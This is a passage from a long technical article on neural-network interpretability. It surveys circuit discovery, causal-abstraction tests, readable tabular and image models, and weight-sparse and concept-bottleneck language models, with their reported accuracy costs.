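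Their main example is a curve-detecting circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Early neurons respond to simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. The researchers tested the curve neurons on photographs and on artificial images with different colours and fillings, to rule out that the neurons responded only to certain curved objects. One of the researchers then used this account to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the trained circuit did.

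The handmade detector is unusually good evidence for premise (2), because a detector built from a false account of the circuit would probably have worked poorly. A few sentences can describe what 50,000 parameters do accurately enough for someone to rebuild the circuit, which no list of pixel scores would allow.

However, Kästner and Crook want explanations of how whole systems work, and curve detection is one early step among many in InceptionV1. Accounts of circuits can also be wrong, as Cammarata found when re-examining the car circuit in the same network. Kästner and Crook accept that tracing circuits is slow and expensive, and they recommend using it alongside other methods. Their case therefore supports only the conclusion that a tested circuit reduces internal opacity for the computation it covers, which an attribution rarely does.

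### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Different circuits can account for the same behaviour. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two circuits, f and g, and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5. It gives the right answer in all four exclusive-or cases, and still does when either circuit is ablated. A researcher who found only f would report that the network counts its inputs, while one who found only g would report that it compares them.

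The companion score that Arora and colleagues use would reveal this mistake. Ablating f leaves all the network's answers unchanged, so f cannot be the whole explanation. Testing only whether a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour would miss this.

Many algorithms can also match a single network, as Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 (cited in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The circuit f is an example if any output above 0.5 counts as 1. On one account, f counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. On another, it computes whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first is true. Both accounts correctly predict the output after any swap of a single hidden activation among the four input cases.

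A more precise test can separate them. When researchers patch the second neuron at (1, 1), the exact output is 2, as the counting account predicts. An account with only yes-or-no steps cannot explain that value. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from coarse tests. Two accounts that still agree on every test may describe the same process in different amounts of detail, like a recipe with the single step "make a white sauce" and one that lists the steps for making it. Non-uniqueness is more serious when the remaining accounts predict different behaviour on new inputs, because people then need to know which is right.

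### Matching a network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Each intermediate value in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network's activations, and changing that part must affect the output in the same way as changing the value. In a large network, a value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer under the corresponding swap.

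Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The theorem has some further conditions, which they consider reasonable:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
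- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Each input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them, look up what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set the activations to make the network produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the test was meant to find in the network.

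Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested first checks the order of the names. With a complicated map, Pythia language models with random parameters matched this algorithm 100% of the time, though they couldn't do the task at all. As with saliency maps that look the same for untrained networks, a score that an untrained model can reach is no evidence about what a trained one has learned.

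One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't act as look-up tables. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only after full training. They find this suggestive but see no principled reason to allow only linear maps, since networks seem to encode some information nonlinearly. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

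Another reply is to test the map on new material. The complicated map failed when the training and test sentences used different names. This reply seems better because it doesn't depend on a theory of how networks store information. It is incomplete, though, because Sutter and colleagues' maps did work on unseen examples with familiar names. A match is much more convincing if it holds after a real change of material and the same procedure fails on an untrained copy of the model.

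The theorem doesn't undermine the grammar circuit, because mean ablation of single neurons involves no trained map. Attribution graphs are more vulnerable to it, because they rely on transcoders, which are trained to imitate the model. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different mechanism from the model's. In their tests, one layer after an intervention, the effects in the replacement model and the real model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

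### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Finding a circuit also means searching through subsets of neurons, and even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. Testing neurons one at a time is faster, but it can miss neurons that matter. In the network that adds f and g, with only the first input on, f's counting neuron and g's first neuron each contribute 1 to the total. Ablating either one leaves the total at 1 and the answer unchanged, so neither neuron seems to matter, but ablating both changes the answer.

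Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study circuit searches using complexity theory. They show that many basic problems, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, are intractable in the worst case, and that often even approximating the answer is intractable. Assuming that P and NP differ, no fast method can therefore guarantee finding the smallest circuit for every network.

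This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, as the grammar circuit shows. Arora and colleagues took the highest-scoring neurons, with no guarantee that a smaller set wouldn't work. If 150 neurons would have been enough, an explanation with 200 is somewhat longer than necessary but no less accurate. Testing a proposed circuit on a few thousand sentences is also quick, even if the circuit was hard to find.

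The lack of a guarantee matters more when people want to rule something out. If a search for a circuit that handles malicious requests finds nothing, the circuit may not exist or the search may have missed it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this by pursuing automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

Kästner and Crook reply to the broader worry that models with billions of parameters are too complex for this approach. They point out that researchers look for patterns, and that the same pattern often recurs. InceptionV1, for example, has families of neurons that detect the same shape at different angles, so explaining one neuron explains much about the others. How much this shortens the explanation of a large language model depends on how often its circuits repeat.

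## Readable networks for tables and images, and their accuracy

Premise (4) in the argument for explainable AI is that networks built to be readable perform as well as others. Many people assume instead that a readable model must be less accurate. How much accuracy it loses depends partly on the data, because a column in a table, such as income, already means something to people in a way that a single pixel in a photograph doesn't.

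### Where the supposed trade-off comes from

The best-known chart of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability comes from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed it to researchers who might apply for funding from the agency's new programme. The chart plots prediction accuracy against explainability for about a dozen kinds of model. It shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable.

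The chart is not based on measurements. Its explainability axis is labeled "notional", and Gunning and Aha call it a "notional graph" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, although they add that there seems to be "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. DARPA was betting that researchers could overcome this tension, since it asked them for more explainable models that kept a high level of performance.

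Rudin, best known for objecting to post-hoc explanation, calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. She asks which algorithms anyone would use to draw a chart of this trade-off from real data, since comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair. She also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset, because people can improve the data after interpreting a model's results. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions much more, and the most accurate models the team found were simple ones with meaningful inputs.

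Her other main example is COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, so if clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

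The fact that three rules matched COMPAS is a good argument against buying it, but weak evidence about opacity from internal complexity. Rudin writes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, and that people could probably understand it if its maker published it. If so, COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, not because it is too complex to read. She also reports that readable and standard machine-learning methods predict reoffending about equally well, which is more relevant here.

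### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the usual definition of a Rashomon set, which in slightly different notation is

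R = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h\*) + ε }

H is the collection of models under consideration, L is the loss, h\* is the best model in H, and ε is the extra loss that people are willing to accept. The hope is that a large Rashomon set will contain a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that it does under certain assumptions, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) sketches the argument:

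1. Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a whole ball of models, meaning one model and everything within some distance of it.
2. Suppose that every complex model has a simpler one within that distance. For example, a polynomial of lower degree might approximate one of higher degree.
3. The simpler approximation to the model at the centre of the ball is then also in the ball, so its loss is within ε of the best.

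If the set contains several separate balls, it contains at least that many simpler models.

The second assumption can fail. On the four exclusive-or cases, the networks f and g both have zero loss, while the best weighted sum has a squared error of 0.25. If ε is 0.1, the Rashomon set contains f, g and countless variants of them, but no weighted sum. Having many good models doesn't help if no simple model can express the pattern in the data.

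The argument is more promising when the data are noisy. Suppose that chance reverses a quarter of the answers, as it might in data about loan repayment. The best possible squared error is then 0.1875, while the best weighted sum still has an error of 0.25. The gap has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.0625, so the weighted sum now belongs to the set, but it is still useless because it always outputs 0.5. Whether a Rashomon set contains anything useful therefore depends on how small ε is, as well as on how many models the set contains.

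According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, noise also contributes indirectly, because it forces people to choose from a simpler collection of models, where a larger fraction look about equally good. People can roughly check whether many models are about equally good by trying several algorithms. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) observes that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data, and suggests that the Rashomon effect may be why simple models do so well there.

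Even where the argument works, "simple" means something like a polynomial of lower degree, which might also be unreadable with 30 inputs. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the simple model. Finding the best short list of rules is hard in the worst case, though the algorithm that produced the three Florida rules solved it in under a minute. The theory makes accurate readable models plausible for noisy tables, but only experiments can show how close they come to the accuracy of less readable ones.

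### Additive models

Much of the recent work on readable models for tables concerns additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results:

F(x) = β + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₙ(xₙ)

Here β is a constant and each s is a function of one input. For yes-or-no questions, a fixed function turns the total into a probability. The bank's points rule is an additive model whose curves are both straight lines. A more flexible model might give the first missed payment more weight than the fifth.

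In a neural additive model, each curve comes from a small neural network. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from large numbers of small decision trees. People can read either model by plotting its curves. A small network may have thousands of parameters that nobody understands, but it has only one input, so a plot shows everything it computes.

The price of this is that one input can never change the effect of another. Any additive model of two inputs satisfies

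F(0, 0) + F(1, 1) = F(0, 1) + F(1, 0)

because each side contains the constant twice and each of s₁(0), s₁(1), s₂(0) and s₂(1) once. Exclusive-or needs the left side to be 0 and the right side to be 2. However flexible the curves are, the best an additive model can do is output 0.5 in all four cases, which is no better than a weighted sum.

One interaction term, a function of both inputs together, solves the problem. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network f is exactly

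f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The first two terms are additive, and a person could read the last one from a heat map. EBMs can include such terms for pairs of inputs. But 30 inputs have 435 pairs, and a model with 435 heat maps would be about as hard to understand as a network, so in practice EBMs keep only the pairs that help most. They still can't capture patterns that involve three or more inputs at once.

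### How accurate readable models are on tables

Accuracy depends a great deal on which readable model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. In regression, where the answer is a number, EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data) were the most accurate, and linear models were near the bottom. In classification, the EBM was only slightly ahead, and most of the others were hard to tell apart in accuracy. A chart like DARPA's, with a decision tree as its readable model, would therefore have exaggerated how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, at least in regression. The methods that do the most to keep a model small also took much longer to train.

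*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models, including opaque ones, in 68,500 runs on 20 datasets. It concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This is a fairly weak claim, since it only denies that a readable model is always less accurate.

A larger comparison comes from Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. These are some of their average accuracies, in percent, on four collections of classification datasets:

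| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| Neural additive model | 82.7 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| RealMLP | 84.6 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The first three models are readable. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. RealMLP is a modern version of the ordinary layered network, and CatBoost combines many decision trees. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a large network that takes a whole training table as part of its input and needs no further training on it.

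With every dataset counted equally, the EBM is 0.4 points behind RealMLP, 1.1 behind CatBoost and 3.5 behind TabICLv2. The neural additive model is 1.3 points behind RealMLP. So premise (4) is nearly true of these tables if the "other" networks are ordinary ones, but clearly false if they include the best networks available.

The models did worse at predicting numbers. On 119 regression datasets, the EBM's typical error was 60% of the spread of the answers, compared with 54% for CatBoost and 48% for the foundation model TabICLv2. The EBM's errors were therefore about a quarter larger than TabICLv2's.

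Eisenberg and colleagues gave every model at most 1,600 rows of training data. With more data, an opaque model has more chance to learn interactions that an additive one can't represent. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) used 51 hand-picked datasets with up to 250,000 training rows and rated models by the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means that a model should win 91% of its comparisons. In one set of results, the EBM had 1292 points, LightGBM (another tree-based model) had 1532, and RealMLP had 1569. At those ratings, the EBM would lose to LightGBM about four times in five.

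This is compatible with a gap of one percentage point, though it sounds much worse. Elo depends on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that is always slightly worse gets a very low rating. The size of the gap is more useful for deciding whether readability is worth the loss in accuracy.

### When the best tabular model is a large network

Rudin wrote in 2018, when the most accurate models for tables were mostly collections of decision trees. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), foundation models have since replaced them as the strongest predictors on standard tables. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters. It has 1866 points on the current TabArena leaderboard, while the best tree-based model in the developer's comparison has 1404, so it should beat that model about 93% of the time. These ratings aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the competitors have changed.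 Foundation models are weaker on tables where the future differs from the past and on very large tables, and tuned ordinary networks still lead on some of these.

Some researchers have attached a readable last step to a foundation model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) makes each prediction a weighted average of the answers in the training data, using weights that people can inspect. An applicant refused a loan could see which earlier borrowers counted most. The paper reports an accuracy of 82.88% on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the foundation model it builds on. Eisenberg and colleagues found a larger gap when they tested the approach, which scored between 0.5 and 4.6 points below TabICLv2.

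Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL³, computes a new weighted sum for each case. It first fits one weighted sum to the foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For a new applicant, it then uses the foundation model's activations to find up to 400 similar people in the training data, and fits a correction to them. The final score is exactly the sum of the inputs' contributions, measured from a baseline. TICL³ is on average 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2, but more accurate than CatBoost on 266 of the 386 datasets.

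Only the method's last step is readable, though, because an opaque network decides which people count as similar, and that choice determines the weights. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that an input with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction by changing which people the method selects. On ten datasets, the shared weighted sum alone was right 76% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 90%. Most of the method's advantage over a plain weighted sum therefore depends on the opaque network.

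A readable model can also be a poor guide to the data. Eisenberg and colleagues created four artificial tasks in which they knew which inputs determined each answer, and these inputs varied from case to case. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it identified those inputs. The EBM averaged 0.46 and TICL³ 0.54, but LIME, applied after training to the opaque TabICLv2, averaged 0.71. People reading the EBM would know how it reached its answers, but they would learn less about which inputs determined the correct answers. This doesn't matter to someone concerned only with internal opacity, but a scientist might reasonably prefer the opaque model.

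### Three readable designs for images

An additive model of a photograph would be useless, because a single pixel's brightness is almost no evidence of whether the picture shows a dog. A decision tree with pixels as inputs wouldn't be readable because, as Tull and colleagues explain, a model is readable only if its internal parts stand for something people understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* accepts that readability means something different for images, but argues that even there, people don't have to choose between an accurate opaque model and a less accurate readable one.

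Researchers have tried several ways to give image networks meaningful parts. Concept bottleneck networks have a layer of named concepts, prototype networks compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, and B-cos networks produce an exact weighted sum of the pixels. Each starts from an ordinary architecture, so it can be compared with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The bird tasks cover 200 species, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories of objects and animals.

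| Design | Task | Accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, trained in one go | Birds | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, trained in two separate parts | Birds | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Concept bottleneck without human labels (ResNet-50) | ImageNet | 72.0% | 76.1% |
| Prototypes (VGG-19) | Birds, cropped | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| Prototypes (ResNet-34) | Birds, cropped | 79.2% | 82.3% |
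| B-cos (ResNet-50) | ImageNet | 75.9% | 76.1% |

These results date from 2019 to 2024, and larger networks now do much better on both tasks. The table shows how much accuracy each design lost at a given size, and that loss may differ for today's largest models.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck networks in their current form in 2020. The first part of the network gives a photograph a score for each of a list of concepts, such as "red wing" or "hooked bill". The second part sees only these scores. For the birds it is a weighted sum:

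score of species k = bₖ + Σ wₖⱼ · cⱼ

Here cⱼ is the score for concept j, and wₖⱼ is how strongly that concept counts for species k. Training needs photographs that people have labelled with both the concepts and the species. The bird task used 112 concepts.

People can read the step from concepts to species and correct the concept scores it uses. On X-rays of arthritic knees, correcting two of the concept scores reduced the network's typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Even without corrections, the bottleneck didn't make the arthritis predictions less accurate. But the step from pixels to concepts is an ordinary deep network, so nobody can say in general why it gives a bird a high score for "red wing".

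The readable step can also mislead, because concept scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose two species both have red wings, and no other concept on the list separates them. A network whose two parts are trained together might give one species a score of 0.9 for "red wing" and the other a score of 0.7. Both scores mean "yes", but the second part can calculate 10c − 8, where c is the score, and get +1 for the first species and −1 for the second. The explanation will be that the wing is red, although the network told the species apart using other information encoded in the size of the score.

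Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their network scored each image on only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and used those scores to tell odd digits from even ones. None of the images contained a 4 or a 5, so accurate scores would all have been close to zero and useless for the task. The network still did considerably better than chance.

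Researchers can prevent this by training the two parts separately, with the second part learning from the human labels instead of the first part's scores, so that it cannot learn a hidden code. On the bird images, this lowers accuracy by another 4.1 points, leaving the network 6.5 points less accurate than an ordinary one. Part of the jointly trained version's accuracy may therefore have come from leakage. Researchers can also round each score to 0 or 1, which removes the code but also discards genuine uncertainty.

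In 2022, Marton Havasi and colleagues proposed adding an unnamed channel for information that the concepts miss as another solution. This recovers accuracy and is more transparent than leakage, but people can no longer read everything the answer depends on. A longer list of concepts would also help, if someone could afford to label them.

To avoid that expense, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues had a language model write the list of concepts and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to supply the scores. This made the design practical for ImageNet but lowered accuracy by about four points. The meaning of a concept also then depends on another opaque network. Developers have also put concept layers into language models.

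### Prototypes that match for the wrong reasons

Chaofan Chen and colleagues built a network in 2019 that classifies a bird by comparing it with patches of training photographs. It learns ten of these prototypes for each species. For each prototype, it finds the closest patch in the new photograph and calculates

similarity = ln( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

where d is the distance between the two patches' activations and ε is a small number. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a patch at distance 1 scores 0.7. A weighted sum of the similarities gives the answer. The network can therefore support its answer by showing that this bird's head looks like that one's.

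The effect of prototypes on accuracy depended on the underlying architecture. They made the older VGG networks more accurate but lowered the accuracy of ResNet-152 by 3.5 points, the largest loss in the comparison.

People can see which patches the network matched and how much each match counted, but not why it rated the patches as similar. The network computes similarity from the distance between activations, which come from an ordinary deep network. A person looking at two matched heads will probably assume that their shape or colour mattered.

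Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that this assumption can be wrong. They could make a prototype match a completely different part of a photograph by changing the photograph in ways too small for people to notice. Compressing an image file also changed the similarities the network computed, although the patches still looked the same to people. The explanation "this looks like that" can therefore be accurate about the network's activations even when people can't see the resemblance.

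Meike Nauta and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with PIP-Net, which is trained on two altered versions of each photograph, for example with different colours or cropping, and learns to give matching patches the same prototypes. Its prototypes correspond much more consistently to one part of a bird. With a newer architecture, it reached about 84% accuracy on the bird photographs, so the fix doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. However, it covers only the kinds of alteration its designers thought to include, and an attacker would look for others.

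### B-cos networks

B-cos networks, which Moritz Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, change what a neuron computes. Instead of adding a bias and applying ReLU, a B-cos neuron keeps its list of weights w at length 1 and computes

output = |cos θ|^(B−1) × (w·x)

where w·x is the usual weighted sum, θ is the angle between the weights and the input, and B is a number greater than 1, such as 2. The extra factor shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For example, with B = 2, weights of (1, 0) and an input of (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sum and the cosine are both 0.6, so the output is 0.36. An input of (1, 0) would give 1.

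For that first input, the neuron acts exactly like a weighted sum with weights of (0.6, 0). The same is true of every layer, so the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of the pixels for each photograph:

output = W(x) · x

A ReLU network can be rewritten in a similar way, but with a constant left over. Near (1, 1), for example, f is 2 − x₁ − x₂, and the 2 doesn't belong to either input. In a B-cos network, the pixels' contributions add up to the whole output. Training also pushes the weights to align with whatever the network detects, so W(x) plotted as an image often shows a recognisable object, such as the dog's face without the background.

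Using a B-cos network barely reduces accuracy, as the ImageNet result shows. Shreyash Arya and colleagues found in 2024 that engineers can convert an ordinary trained network into a B-cos network with relatively little further training.

B-cos networks also reveal the least of the three designs. They have no named concepts or stored examples, so people learn which pixels contributed but not what the network identified them as. The weights are exact for one photograph but change with the next, so people can't use them to predict what the network would do if the dog turned its head.

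## Language models built to be readable, and what they cost

Premise (4), that networks built to be readable perform as well as others, matters most for language models, where no short list of rules can replace a large network. Some researchers train language models with so few connections that people can follow each one. Others leave most of the model unchanged and add a layer of named concepts just before the output.

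### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary language model almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to thousands of others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models with mostly zero weights, trained at OpenAI to predict Python code. (A transformer is the standard design for language models.) After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, from all the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

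Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they used a search procedure to look for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else frozen at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those the procedure found in dense models (models with almost no zero weights) that predicted code about equally well. When they ablated a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed.

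One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes, which are neurons and similar small parts, and 9 nonzero weights connecting them. It works like this:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron in that layer is positive at a double quotation mark and negative at a single one.
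3. At the end of the text, an attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there.
4. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value makes it close with a single one.

This is about as readable as the exclusive-or network f.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes one level of a list or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and the model closes two levels if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly closes two levels. But two in 40 tokens average 0.05, so it would wrongly close only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from this account that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that stray brackets in an earlier comment would make it close too many levels.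 Both predictions were right for the full model, not only for the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

These are among the best explanations so far of part of a language model. However, Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

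### When a small circuit is the wrong one

A search for the smallest circuit can also find one that the model doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which "is" should follow a sentence about a boy and "when" should follow one about a girl. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

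Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people were opposite sexes. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun that didn't match the second name, so they failed when both people were the same sex. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it can't have relied on that rule.

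Drori blames the search procedure, not sparse training. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of to their average values, and thinks in hindsight that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The 16-fold figure comes from the search alone, so it is weaker evidence than the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted new mistakes by the full model.

### Explaining single weights

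If a sparse model is fully readable, people should be able to say what each weight is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the weaker claim that a short description can specify when a weight matters. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a small program to identify those places, using a rule such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

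To check a description, they removed the weight and restored it first only in the places the description picked out, then only in the rest of the text. Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it in the described places undoes 90% of this rise, and restoring it in the rest of the text undoes 5%, the description scores 0.90, the lower of 90% and 95% (100% − 5%). A description passed if it scored at least 0.75 and picked out no more than half of the text.

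| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a description that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly makes a difference. Roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count zero weights as explained, since they do nothing, which means most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. This count is generous, because 85% of the weights that do something in the first model have no reliable description. The share that can be described may be higher than these results show, since the programs could refer only to nearby words and not to meaning. However, knowing when a weight matters is less informative than knowing what it computes.

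### The price of sparse weights

For a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Gao and colleagues found that larger models improve this trade-off. When they increased the total number of parameters but kept the number of nonzero ones the same, the loss fell and the circuits shrank, probably because there were more possible places for each connection. However, they have not yet managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Qwen3-32B has about a thousand times as many.

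Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Under the rough scaling law from 2020 that links loss to training computation, a sparse model would have a loss about 26% higher than a dense model trained with the same computation if the gap is 100-fold, and about 41% higher if it is 1,000-fold.

Better engineering could reduce this inefficiency but probably not remove it. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights of a sparse model are scattered. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In an informal note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight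 sparsity*, a member of the team calls the inefficiency "a terrible cost" and says they accept the downside of having to train new models to get clean circuits.

Other changes to training have smaller drawbacks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention a 2022 experiment in which replacing the function inside each neuron with the softmax linear unit gave more neurons a single recognisable meaning without making the model worse at predicting text. Barez and colleagues list further designs, including models with sparse attention. But sparse weights also make it easier to follow how the neurons combine.

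### Bridges to existing models

Sparse models are unlikely to become as capable as the best dense ones, so Gao and colleagues also tried using sparse models to interpret dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They trained for accurate translation, and for runs that start in one model and finish in the other to give the same output as the dense model alone.

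Researchers can then change a readable part of the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. For a text that opened with a double quotation mark, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark from double to single. The translated change made the dense model much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

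Bridges are a post-hoc method, since they leave the dense model unchanged. The main risk is that the sparse model might reach the same outputs in a different way. The two experiments used a dense model with only four layers. They show that the dense and sparse models store some information in corresponding places, but don't establish that the models share whole circuits.

### A layer of named concepts

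Concept bottlenecks, which make an image classifier's answer depend on scores for named concepts, also exist for language. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built models that classify text and others that write it. The classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary models and sometimes more so. In the models that write text, people can use the neurons that represent concepts to detect harmful content or steer the output. But the concepts, such as kinds of news story, were specific to each task, so they couldn't describe everything a general-purpose model writes about.

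Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters and a far larger set of concepts. According to the company's later paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, language models wrote short tags for passages from 6.6 million documents, and the company grouped the tags into about 33,000 concepts. In a small test of 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted lists of typical words. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

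An ordinary transformer does most of the work and produces a list of activations h for each token. The concept layer then splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model discovers in training, and the residual ε is whatever remains. The last step is linear, so the score of each possible output token y also splits into three parts:

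score of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of weights for that token. Each concept's contribution is therefore exact. For example, if the concept "risk" would add 2 to the score of "danger" at full strength, and its strength is 0.5, it contributes 1.

Training combines four losses:

- The language loss rewards correct predictions of missing words.
- The concept loss rewards finding the labelled concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model has to find a concept somewhere in the passage. If its probabilities for "risk" at three words are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, its probability for the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
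- The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce whatever the labelled ones miss.
- The independence loss penalises overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts.

For much of training, the company also often fed the correct labels into the last step instead of the model's estimates, to make the model less likely to encode other information in the concept strengths.

### How well Steerling-8B performs

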